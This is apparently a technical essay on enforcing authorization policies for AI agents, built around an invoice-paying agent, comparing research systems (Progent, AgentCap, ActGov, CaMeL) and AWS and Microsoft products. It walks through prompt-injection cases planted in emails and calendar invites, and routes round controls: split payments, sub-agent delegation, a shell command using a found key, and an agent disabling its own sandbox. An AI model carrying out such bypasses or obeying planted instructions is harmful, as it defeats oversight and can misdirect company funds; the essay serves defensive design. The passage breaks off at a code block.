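A payment reaches Rule 7 only if none of the first six rules applies, so the rule is less alarming than it looks on its own. If somebody moved it to the top, the other six would never apply.

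Suppose the agent has already paid out $18,000 today when an approved furniture maker sends invoice 88 for $12,000, against an open purchase order. The agent makes four calls:

| Call | Paid today before the call | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $4,000 toward invoice 88 | $18,000 | 7 | Allow |
| Pay another $4,000 toward invoice 88 | $22,000 | 5 | Ask |
| Pay $4,000 toward invoice 89, from the same vendor | $22,000 | 6 | Ask |
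| Upload the vendor list to a spreadsheet service | $22,000 | 11 | Deny |

All three payments are below $5,000, so a rule that checked only the amount of each call would have allowed them. Rule 5 catches the second payment because it would bring the total for the invoice to $8,000. An agent that can't pay $12,000 at once may try smaller sums just to finish its task, without anyone being dishonest.

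The third call gets around rule 5 because the vendor has billed part of the same order under a new invoice number, and the engine counts each invoice separately. Rule 6 stops the payment only because of the agent's other activity that day. On a day with less activity, the furniture maker could send three $4,000 invoices and collect the whole $12,000 without the clerk seeing any of them. Counting by purchase order would close this gap, but the clerk would then have to approve genuine monthly instalments once their total passed $5,000.

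### Limits on totals

Surapani and colleagues call limits on totals "aggregation bounds" and rank them, together with runtime enforcement, as the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Even a single agent can exceed such a limit. Suppose the daily limit is $25,000, the engine has counted $22,000 so far, and two payments of $3,000 arrive at the same moment. The engine adds each payment separately to $22,000, gets $25,000 and allows it, so the day ends at $28,000. To prevent this, the engine has to check the limit and reserve the money in one step, then release the reservation if the payment fails.

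If ten invoice agents each have a daily limit of $25,000, the company can lose $250,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. A shared counter can cap the total at $25,000, but it makes every payment depend on one service. If that service goes down, the company either stops paying or pays without a limit. Giving each agent a fixed share of $2,500 avoids that dependency, but busy agents will run out while idle ones leave their share unused, and no agent can pay an invoice above $2,500.

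Delegation is another way around the limit. AgentCap, built by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, gives each capability token a budget of calls, and a sub-agent's budget can't exceed its parent's. But if an agent with ten calls creates three sub-agents with ten calls each, every token meets that condition, and the sub-agents can make thirty calls between them. To prevent this, the system also has to deduct the calls a parent hands out from the calls it has left. A call budget also doesn't limit how much money each call may move.

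The company must also decide which actions count toward the same total. A bank transfer and a purchase on the company card may go through different tools with separate counters, and one vendor may appear in the database under two names. A limit that resets at midnight lets an agent pay $25,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $25,000 ten minutes later. Totals for information are harder to set. A limit of ten vendor records per call won't stop an agent from reading ten thousand records in a thousand calls, and there is no obvious number of records at which reading becomes a leak.

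### How three research systems build policies

Three research systems try to produce suitable rules for many tasks, and researchers have tested all three on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace chat) settings, and plants an attacker's instructions in the emails, web pages and other material that the agent's tools return. Version 1.2.2 has 97 tasks and 949 combinations of a task with an attack. Testers measure how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Measuring attacks alone isn't enough, because a system could stop every attack by blocking every tool call.

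*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy for each task. Each rule names a tool and the permitted values of its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The model can't foresee everything a task will need, so it may propose changes along the way. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, then checks whether a change would allow any call that the old policy blocked. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but new permissions need approval.

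In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. The model proposes permission to read mail and post messages, and this expansion needs approval.
3. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting permission to that name. This takes effect without approval.
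4. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver flags an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues guarantee that permissions never grow without approval, but the model's first policy can still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the approver, which a company can set to accept every expansion automatically.

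AgentCap relies on rules that people write before the agent runs. The agent requests a capability for each tool call, and the system issues one only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system hasn't isolated the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
2. The capability exists in the company's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source and don't come only from, say, the text of an email.
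4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any capabilities that this one requires.
7. The new capability wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

The fourth condition is weaker than it sounds, because the model supplies the purpose and may be wrong or misled. It mainly prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for. In the sample bank policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must first hold the capability to check the balance.

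The trust score can make mistakes expensive. An agent starts at 0.8, loses 30% of its score after each denied or abnormal action, and regains 1% of the distance to 1 after each normal one. The sample bank policy requires 0.8 to send money. A single denial would therefore bring an agent down to 0.56, and by my own arithmetic it would

 need 79 normal actions in a row before it could pay anyone again. An attacker who can't steal money this way might still stop the company's payments with one malicious email.

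Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies from the tool and task descriptions and froze them before testing. The policies cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Each test was run only once, so there is no estimate of the margin of error. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o targeted the agent's written answer rather than a tool, used tool arguments the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The median time per check was below 0.2 milliseconds.

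In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code collects most of the facts about a call at run time, and a language model fills in those that require reading text, such as whether a recipient came from the user or from an untrusted message. The model has to choose from a fixed list of values, and fixed rules then determine the decision. An attacker may still trick the model into recording a false fact, but can't change how the rules apply to the recorded facts. Another model drafts the rules in advance from tool descriptions, normal tasks and past attacks. A solver checks whether they violate set safety conditions, and people review them before use.

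| Test | Agent's model | Defence | Attack success, without and with the defence | Loss of task success when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | AgentCap | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3 points |
| AgentDojo, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | AgentCap | 33.2% → 0% | 7 points |
| AgentDojo, by Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | ActGov | 6.1% → 0% | 12 points |
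| AgentDojo, by Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Progent | 6.1% → 0.8% | 6 points |
| AgentDyn, by Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | ActGov | 8.6% → 0.7% | 17 points |
| AgentDyn, by Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Progent | 8.6% → 1.4% | 55 points |

The two groups' figures aren't directly comparable. Attacks on undefended agents worked several times as often in the AgentCap tests as in the ActGov tests, so there was much more to prevent. In the ActGov tests on AgentDojo, the defence stopped an attack that worked 6% of the time, but it also made the agent fail an extra 12% of its ordinary tasks. That trade-off may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for drafting replies.

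AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to find out from a website or message whom it should deal with. Progent's losses there suggest that rules a model writes on the spot become too narrow when the task keeps changing. ActGov also did poorly on unfamiliar work, completing only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks with rules developed on AgentDojo, compared with 60% with rules developed on AgentDyn. With the AgentDojo rules it blocked every attack, but mostly because it blocked actions indiscriminately.

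### When checks help an agent finish its work

A check can also improve task success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a simulated airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbade. The agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and report success. With gpt-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of the failures they observed were silent in this way.

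Four short checks compared each proposed change with the booking database. With these checks, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each, and the share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with fifteen fresh attempts per task gave almost the same gain in task success. The gain came mainly from tasks where a check blocked something, as one would expect if the checks caused it.

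Blocking a forbidden cancellation helped because the cancellation alone would have failed the task. The refusal also came with a reason, and the agent could sometimes find a permitted alternative. On one task, though, the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times.

Most of the improvement came from the rule on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The rule on baggage blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly, but someone looking only at the overall improvement would have kept it.

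The checks didn't help when the tools already enforced the policy. In a simulated shop whose tools rejected forbidden changes, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks. The difference could be chance, although a mistake in one check probably contributed. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, the checks never blocked anything. With gpt-5.2, a stronger model, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test and treat the result as suggestive. They also used the same tasks to write the checks and to measure them, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

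Companies shouldn't copy the experimental system's practice of allowing a call when a check crashes. This avoids blocking good work in an experiment, but on a payment platform, an attacker would only need to find an input that crashes the check. The platform should refuse the call or ask for approval instead.

### Who writes the rules

The baggage rule shows that people who understand a policy can still turn it into a bad rule. People also struggle to keep up as a company adds tools. Someone still has to decide what the company wants, though, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't make up for a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source.

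A second option is to translate existing policy documents into code. VeriGuard, a 2025 system described by Zhang and colleagues, turns explicit safety requests and descriptions of an agent into executable policies, then verifies that the code meets its stated conditions. This suits rules such as "payments above $5,000 need the clerk's approval". If the handbook says that "unusual" payments need approval, the translator has to invent a definition, and verification will only confirm that the code follows it. The clerk's manager should therefore review the definition, preferably with examples of payments it would block.

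A model can write rules much faster than a person and adapt them to each task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let three models write ActGov's rules without human review. Attack success stayed below 1%, but the agent completed only 28% to 53% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 60% under the reviewed rules. The difference isn't due to review alone, because a stronger model wrote the reviewed rules and they went through more rounds of revision. The models' mistakes mostly made the rules too strict, but a benchmark can miss rules that are too permissive, because an excessive permission affects the results only if one of the benchmark's attacks uses it.

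The overlap of the four limits suggests a sensible way to divide the work between people and a model. People set the agent's grant and the company's ceiling, which change rarely and affect every task. A model can propose the scope of each task inside those limits. If it proposes too broad a scope, the other limits still prevent the agent from paying $7,000 or using a bank account that changed yesterday.

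### What rules can't capture

Reddy and colleagues accept a version of the objection that no set of rules can fully capture a request in ordinary language. Their method works only for rules that a program can decide from the current records and the details of the call, not for those that need interpretation or judgment. Suppose the clerk says, "Handle this morning's invoices, but hold anything that looks odd." No database field records whether an invoice looks odd, and the clerk might not be able to say what she means until she sees one.

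Rules can't capture everything in a request, but they can limit the harm when an agent misunderstands it. Suppose the rules allow payments only to approved vendors, at the account on record and against an open order. If the agent pays an odd-looking invoice for $2,400, a clerk may have to ask the vendor for the money back, but the rules have kept the agent from sending $200,000 to a stranger.

Companies can also replace some judgments with rules by recording the facts those judgments depend on. A policy engine can't enforce "Pay only if the goods arrived" if the warehouse supervisor only tells the clerk about deliveries in person. Once he enters them in the purchasing system, the engine can enforce it with a one-line rule. Keeping these records is extra work for people who may see no benefit in it, so companies will probably do it for payments long before they do it for actions where mistakes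 cost less.

The objection is strongest when the harm is in the text itself, such as a draft reply to a vendor that includes a rival's prices. The engine can check that the draft is going to the right vendor, but not whether the text discloses those prices.

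## Where the rules are enforced

The invoice company applies its eleven rules at the gateway in front of the payment tool, one of six placements that Surapani and colleagues compare. Where a rule is placed determines which facts it can use and which actions bypass it.

Two of the places where rules can be enforced are in the harness. A guard beside the model checks each tool call as the model produces it. A check in the orchestrating runtime, the code that runs the agent's steps and starts its sub-agents, can also use the history of the task. A wrapper is code around a single tool, while a gateway is a separate server that handles traffic to many tools. A sandbox confines the agent's process, so the operating system decides which files, programs and network addresses the process can reach. The resource itself, here the payment service, can also refuse a request.

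| Placement | What it can inspect | What it can stop | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool names and arguments | Unknown tools and plainly forbidden calls | Calls from a sub-agent or program that doesn't go through the guard |
| Orchestrating runtime | The task, earlier steps, sub-agents | A step that doesn't belong to the task | Agents built on another framework |
| Tool wrapper | The arguments sent to one tool | A payment above the limit | Another tool with the same effect, or a hidden side effect of this one |
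| Gateway | The caller's token, the tool, the arguments | Any call routed through it | A direct connection to the service |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes, network connections | Commands and connections | Programs on other machines, and misuse of a permitted connection |
| The resource | The operation, the record, the credential | Any operation on that resource | A valid credential used for the wrong task |

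### One payment through all six

Suppose the invoice agent also has a shell, a tool for running commands, because somebody wanted it to convert scanned invoices. It is about to pay the paper supplier $2,400, and one of three things goes wrong:

- **Wrong recipient.** A malicious email leads the agent to put a stranger's account number into an otherwise ordinary call to the payment tool.
- **Direct call.** The vendor checker, a sub-agent on another server, still has an old payment key and connects straight to the payment service.
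- **Shell command.** The invoice agent finds the same key in a configuration file and writes a command that sends the payment request itself.

| Placement | Wrong recipient | Direct call | Shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Caught if the guard can look up the vendor's record | Missed | Caught if the guard recognizes the command, which a script can disguise |
| Orchestrating runtime | Caught if the runtime looks up the record or tracks that the number came from an email | Missed, unless the same runtime controls the sub-agent | Caught if the runtime forbids the shell |
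| Wrapper on the payment tool | Caught by comparing the account with the database | Missed | Missed |
| Gateway | Caught in the same way | Missed | Missed |
| Agent's sandbox | Missed, because the connection is permitted | Missed | Caught if the sandbox blocks the payment service's address |
| Payment service | Caught if the service has the approved accounts | Caught if the service accepts only the gateway's credential | Caught under the same condition |

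While the old key works, the payment service will treat both the direct call and the shell command as legitimate, because checks at the resource often identify only the holder of a credential. If the company revokes the key and has the service accept calls only from the gateway, the service will block both. The gateway still has to catch the wrong account number. Checks at the gateway and the payment service together cover all three failures, and I would start with them for payments. The sandbox remains useful for harm that involves no outside service, such as a command that deletes the invoice files.

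### More context or a firmer boundary

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay only the paper supplier, but an email leads it to pay the furniture maker's $4,000 invoice as well. The furniture maker is an approved vendor, the account is correct and the order is open. The payment passes the checks in the wrapper, the gateway and the payment service, because only the runtime has the clerk's request to compare it with.

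Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to enforce a rule. A check near the model has more information about the task but less power to stop an action than a check near the resource. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an external recipient. Without more information about the request, it must either block all email to outside addresses or let this message through.

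The company can reduce the trade-off by passing context to the gateway. If the token identifies the agent's task, the gateway can refuse the furniture maker's payment. But the runtime or the authorization server, not the agent, has to supply the task information.

### Checks inside the agent's own process

Guards, runtime checks and wrappers often run in the same process as the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu call such checks the most common in practice and structurally the weakest. A fault that compromises or crashes the agent can also compromise or crash the check. The team that builds the agent also maintains the check, and changes both in the same release under the same deadline.

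A very small change can remove a check. Strands Agents, AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents, lets a developer configure a sandbox in the agent's code and turn it off with `sandbox: false`. This is a reasonable option for developers, but an agent that can edit its own code or settings may also be able to turn the sandbox off.

Surapani and colleagues also argue that it would be unwise to put the limit on an agent's authority inside the component that training optimizes. Developers train agents against measures that only approximate what they want, and agents sometimes satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, likewise wants a "strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent". AWS sells such layers, but the argument is close to the one made in 1972 for a tamper-proof reference monitor.

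Internal checks are still useful because they can help the agent do its work. Strands Agents describes "steering", which gives the model corrective feedback so that it tries again within the rules, and a gateway policy that acts as the hard limit when steering isn't enough.

### When the policy engine doesn't answer

If the gateway can't reach the policy engine, it must either block the call (failing closed) or let it pass (failing open). For payments, blocking is the better default. A payment that goes out a few hours late is usually a small problem, but if the gateway failed open, an attacker could switch off every rule at once by overloading the engine. The company might let the agent keep drafting replies during an outage, since the clerk reads them before they go out.

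Agents can also make an outage worse. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that an agent may keep retrying after a refusal, whereas a person would read the error and stop. A group of agents could flood the engine just as it recovers, so the gateway should limit retries as well as block calls.

Sometimes the gateway loses the connection after forwarding a payment but before the result comes back, so the money may or may not have moved. Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* warns that the July revision of MCP doesn't make such actions safe to retry, and the design it describes includes a store for replaying earlier results. Without a similar store, the agent could retry and pay the paper supplier twice. Rule 5 wouldn't catch the second payment, because the two $2,400 payments total $4,800, just under the limit for one invoice.

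### How much delay a check adds

Surapani and colleagues judge the delay to be low for a wrapper and moderate for a gateway, but give no timings. Amazon's claim that its gateway checks actions "in milliseconds" is not very precise and comes from the vendor. The AgentCap researchers measured a median of under 0.2 milliseconds per check, which suggests that evaluating a rule takes almost no time. A trip across a network to a separate engine could easily take longer than the evaluation.

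If each check requires a 20-millisecond round trip to an engine on another machine, a task with thirty tool calls takes 0.6 seconds longer. That hardly matters if the model needs several seconds for each step. But in a sandbox, a single shell command may open 10,000 files. Checking every file takes two seconds at 0.2 milliseconds per check, but more than three minutes at 20 milliseconds, so checks on individual files need an engine on the same machine.

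### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A company writes its rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, and stores them in a policy engine. It attaches the engine to a gateway, which intercepts each request before it reaches a tool. The engine denies a request if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it.

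Oswal and Cadeddu object that ordinary API gateways decide which routes a program may use, when the real question is usually about the recipient or the amount. AgentCore's gateway can use those details. A sample in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits only a user called John to process refunds, and only below $500. (The stated requirement was "$500 or less", so the sample refuses a refund of exactly $500.)

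AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the policy applies however a developer builds the agent, provided the agent's traffic goes through an AgentCore gateway. AWS limits the claim to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", so the policy doesn't apply to the vendor checker's direct call or to the shell command.

A company can test rules before enforcing them, but the settings are easy to confuse. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an administrator can set either one policy or the whole engine to log decisions without applying them. If the whole engine is set this way, no policy can block anything, even one set to "ACTIVE". An auditor who checks only the setting on a payment rule could conclude that the rule works when every payment is going through.

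AWS has since let companies add other vendors' text detectors to these policies. IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reported in December that Check Point's detectors were generally available there, including ones for prompt injection and sensitive data. This helps somewhat with the draft reply that contains a rival vendor's prices. The detector scans the text, and the policy turns the result into "allow" or "deny". The policy step is predictable, but the detector can be wrong. With the scored guardrails in AWS's guide, a low threshold blocks legitimate text and a high one may let a leak through.

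AWS Greenlight, announced in December, helps write the rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) says that a language model drafts the rules from material such as company procedures and past tool calls, and that people can see which recorded calls a change would block before they accept it. Greenlight is in preview, and support for systems of several agents is still planned. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) notes that "deterministic" describes how the service enforces the rules, not whether they are right.

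### Two sandboxes from AWS

Greenlight can also send its rules to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that addresses the shell command more directly. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the agent's shell commands, Python code, MCP calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints that share one history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a customer file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script.

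Strands Box also hides configured API keys from the agent. The agent gets a placeholder, and the network checkpoint inserts the real key as a request leaves. If the invoice agent looked for its payment key in a configuration file, it would find only the placeholder, which is useless outside the sandbox.

If a developer grants the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system limits access to that folder, but the policy engine doesn't check reads and writes there against its rules or record them in the shared history. An agent could therefore read customer data from the folder without triggering the rule on web requests. Brooker also acknowledges that the interpreters and network code in Strands Box add to what users have to trust, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass policy. Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to test completely, but this code makes the monitor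 larger. In October, Strands Box was a developer preview for Macs with Apple's own chips, so it suits a programmer's laptop better than a payment server.

AWS's Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, free to download since May, takes a narrower approach and controls only scripts that run through it. Agents write these scripts in a small language that has no direct access to the operating system. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) explains that Rex checks every file operation, network call and process signal against a Cedar policy before it takes effect. Where possible, Rex refers to a file by a handle instead of its path, which makes it harder to swap in another file between the check and the use. An agent with an ordinary shell on the same machine could bypass Rex by using that shell.

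### Microsoft Agent 365 with Defender and Intune

Microsoft spreads its checks across identity, devices and the network. Alongside the Agent 365 registry, Defender detects threats and Intune manages employees' computers. When Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026, Microsoft included network controls for agents from Copilot Studio and for agents on employees' devices. The controls can restrict an agent to approved web destinations, filter risky file transfers and help block malicious prompts.

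Those controls could stop the shell command if the payment service isn't an approved destination. Microsoft doesn't describe them as checking a payment's payee or amount, so the invoice company would still need its gateway for that.

The registry covers agents on other companies' platforms more fully than the enforcement does. Microsoft announced in November that agents from platforms including Salesforce, Google and Amazon AgentCore would automatically receive an Entra identity, with rollout due to finish in December. A company can then revoke an agent's access or apply supported access policies. These controls may keep a Salesforce agent out of another system, but they don't intercept each action it takes inside Salesforce. On some platforms, Agent 365 also shows what an agent did, which helps investigators afterward.

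Press reports conflict on the release status of some components. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) listed the Agent 365 developer kit and Windows 365 for Agents, a service that runs agents on isolated cloud PCs, as in early preview in June. @IT's *「脆弱なコード、データ漏えい、侵害され得るモデル」 開発者の不安をMicrosoftはどう解消するのか* (2026) covered the same announcements but listed both as generally available. A buyer should get the status of each component in writing.

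| Design | Where it acts | Latest reported status in 2026 | What it doesn't intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | Gateway | Generally available (March) | Connections that skip the gateway |
| Check Point detectors in AgentCore | Gateway | Generally available (December) | Actions the company hasn't selected |
| AWS Greenlight | Supplies rules to AgentCore or Strands Box | Preview (December) | Whatever the chosen enforcement point misses |
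| Strands Box | Sandbox | Developer preview, Macs only (October) | Use of directly granted files, as far as its rules are concerned |
| Rex | Script runtime | Open-source release (May) | Scripts and commands run any other way |
| Agent 365 network controls | Network | Generally available (May) | Actions that create no traffic through those controls |
| Defender's blocking of coding agents | Employee's device | Public preview scheduled for June | Agents outside its supported types |
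| Microsoft Execution Container | Operating system | Early preview (June) | Agents that run outside the container |

### Agents nobody registered

Suppose the clerk installs OpenClaw, an agent that runs on her computer, without telling anyone. In May, customers in Microsoft's early-access programme could see which Windows devices were running it and use Intune to block "common ways" of starting it. But a short script that an employee wrote to call a model may not match any agent type Microsoft recognizes, and software on the clerk's work laptop won't find an agent on her home computer.

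AWS is working on a way for its Continuum security service to find agents running in Microsoft's and Google's clouds as well as its own, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for mismatches between sources, such as lists of the code that creates agents, the programs that are running, and the credentials the company has issued. Code for an agent that nobody ever started is harmless, but the security team should investigate a running program that has a valid credential and no known code. Oswal and Cadeddu have built the scanner as a separate library but haven't added it to their running system.

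A gateway that refuses unknown actions can also reveal gaps in a company's rules, such as when a registered agent tries to issue a refund and no rule covers refunds. Oswal and Cadeddu record one row for each type of action, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't fill the database. They store parameter names but not values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

None of this helps with an agent that never contacts the platform. The payment service can still refuse OpenClaw if it accepts only the gateway's credential. If OpenClaw pays through the clerk's browser instead, the company has to rely on the bank's checks, such as a confirmation on her phone.

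### Tools that change after approval

A tool can change after a company approves it. If an update adds an operation under a new name, rule 11 denies it. A change to an existing operation that keeps its name is harder to detect. If the vendor lookup tool starts sending a copy of every record to the tool's maker, the agent still makes the same call with the same arguments, so the gateway allows it.

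Oswal and Cadeddu give a similar example in which somebody replaces one of an agent's software components with a compromised version. The platform correctly identifies the agent, authorizes its actions and records them, but the agent is no longer the one the company approved. They therefore treat an agent's make-up as a separate question that a company cannot answer by checking the agent's individual actions.

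A company that runs a tool on its own servers can record the exact version it approved and refuse to run any other until someone has reviewed the change. The sandbox can also block the tool from connecting to its maker. AgenTRIM, a research system that Surapani and colleagues describe, reconstructs and verifies a tool's interface before an agent uses it. The company would have to repeat that verification after every update.

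A tool that runs on its maker's servers can change without the company receiving any new code. The company can compare the tool's published name, description and parameters with the approved ones, but the tool could start secretly copying data without changing any of them. It's safer to limit what the tool receives. If a lookup needs only a vendor number, the harness shouldn't send the whole invoice.

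### One central layer or checks in each application

Check Point argues that central policy lets a company apply its existing protections without building a separate integration for each agent. I find the argument about ownership more persuasive. When a security team maintains the payment limit, the team building the invoice agent can't remove it to meet a deadline.

But a central layer has less information about each application. The payment service may have a record of already paying an invoice through another channel, while the gateway has records only of the payments it forwarded. Mistakes in a central layer also affect more agents. AWS applies policy changes within a few seconds, so one bad rule could stop every agent that uses the engine before anyone notices.

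Surapani and colleagues recommend combining layers. When every layer must approve an action, a mismatch between their settings does fairly little harm. If the gateway allows payments up to $5,000 but someone has left the payment service's limit at $4,000, payment of a $4,500 invoice fails. This inconveniences the clerk but doesn't lose the company money.

An exception has to be allowed everywhere a limit is enforced. When the clerk approves a $7,000 invoice, the gateway can let the payment through, but a payment service with its own $5,000 limit will still refuse it. The company could raise the service's limit to match the clerk's $20,000 limit, but then anyone who gets past the gateway can spend that much too. It would be better for the service to keep the lower limit and accept a larger payment only with a signed approval for that exact payee and amount.

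## Tracking where information came from

A rule or approval that covers a single call can't prevent harm that results from two calls together. The invoice company no longer wants to check routine drafts, so it now lets the agent email approved vendors itself. The agent may also read the company's confidential price agreement with the paper supplier, which it needs for checking invoices. A rival paper company, also an approved vendor, emails to ask what the company currently pays. Trying to help, the agent opens the agreement and sends the rival the paper supplier's prices, and its permissions allow both actions.

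No rule about a single call can prevent this leak without blocking useful work. The agent has to open the agreement to check invoices, and it has to email the rival to answer ordinary questions about deliveries. A ban on sending prices fails when the agent writes "about 8% less than you charge". If the company blocked all email once the agent had opened the agreement, the agent couldn't ask the paper supplier about its own prices.

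The company's limit depends on whether the email draws on the agreement and whether the recipient is allowed to know what the agreement contains. To apply this limit, a platform has to track provenance, the record of where data came from and what influenced it. Surapani and colleagues keep this record separate from the chain of delegation and want the enforcement point to check both.

### Two labels and four steps

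Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written or altered it, so all emails from vendors are untrusted, even though most are honest.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to agents. For the invoice company it has four steps:

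1. The company labels its sources. The price agreement is trusted, and its readers are the company's staff and the paper supplier. An incoming email is untrusted, and its readers are the sender and the recipients.
2. The platform passes the labels through every operation. A text made from several inputs is untrusted if any input is, and its readers are the people who may read all the inputs.
3. The platform checks the labels before each tool call that has consequences.
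4. The company declares exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the two usual kinds: declassification, which permits a specified release of confidential data, and endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

If *t* is the level of trust and *R* the set of readers, the rule in the second step is

(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *t*₁ and *t*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

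The result is never less strict than either input, so only a declared exception can loosen a label.

Costa and colleagues give two basic checks for the third step. The trust check lets an agent take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The reader check lets an agent send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The invoice company applies the trust check to payments and the reader check to email. The reader check doesn't stop a malicious email from prompting a reply, but it limits what the reply can disclose.

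Here is the leak again, with labels:

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on everything the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk asks the agent to answer vendors' questions | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone |
| 2. The agent reads the rival's email | Untrusted; staff and the rival | Untrusted; staff and the rival |
| 3. The agent reads the price agreement | Trusted; staff and the paper supplier | Untrusted; staff only |
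| 4. The agent writes a reply | Untrusted; staff only | Untrusted; staff only |
| 5. The agent tries to send the reply to the rival | Blocked, because the rival isn't a permitted reader | Untrusted; staff only |

The reply carries the same label however the agent words it, so paraphrasing a price doesn't get it past the check. Without the third step, the rival would still be a permitted reader and the reply would go out.

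In the second example, the company now lets the agent pay one-off suppliers, such as a plumber. The gateway has no account on record to compare for these suppliers, so its check depends only on the trust label.

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on everything the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk asks the agent to pay the plumber for Tuesday's repair | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2. The agent finds the work order, which gives the price as $640 | Trusted | Trusted |
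| 3. The agent opens a PDF from the mailbox and finds an account number | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4. The agent proposes a $640 payment to that account | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5. The payment tool requires trusted data | Blocked and sent to the clerk | Untrusted |

The check can't verify the account number, so it also blocks payment to an honest plumber. The clerk can call the plumber at the phone number in the work order, confirm the account number and endorse it. The agent then restarts with the endorsed account number and doesn't open the PDF.

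### Labels that spread too far

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value as the code copies it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models because they paraphrase, summarize and translate what they read. An email can also influence which tool an agent picks without any of the email's text appearing in the call. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read.

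That assumption soon blocks useful work. Once the agent has opened the PDF, even the $640 from the work order counts as untrusted. If the clerk had asked for ten payments in one run, starting with the plumber's, the platform would block the other nine as well. Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way. After the agent has read mail from two vendors, it may not send anything it writes to either of them.

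Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulated systems that varied in size, in how agents were connected and in which tools each agent had. Some features of a system's structure closely predicted how much useful work was lost, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company can therefore reduce the problem through design, perhaps by giving only one agent access to confidential files. But the study found that design alone can't remove it, so declassification is still needed.

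### CaMeL writes the plan first

One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model uses the tools and a separate, quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the pattern into code. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program before anyone opens the untrusted material. For the plumber, the program might be:

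```python
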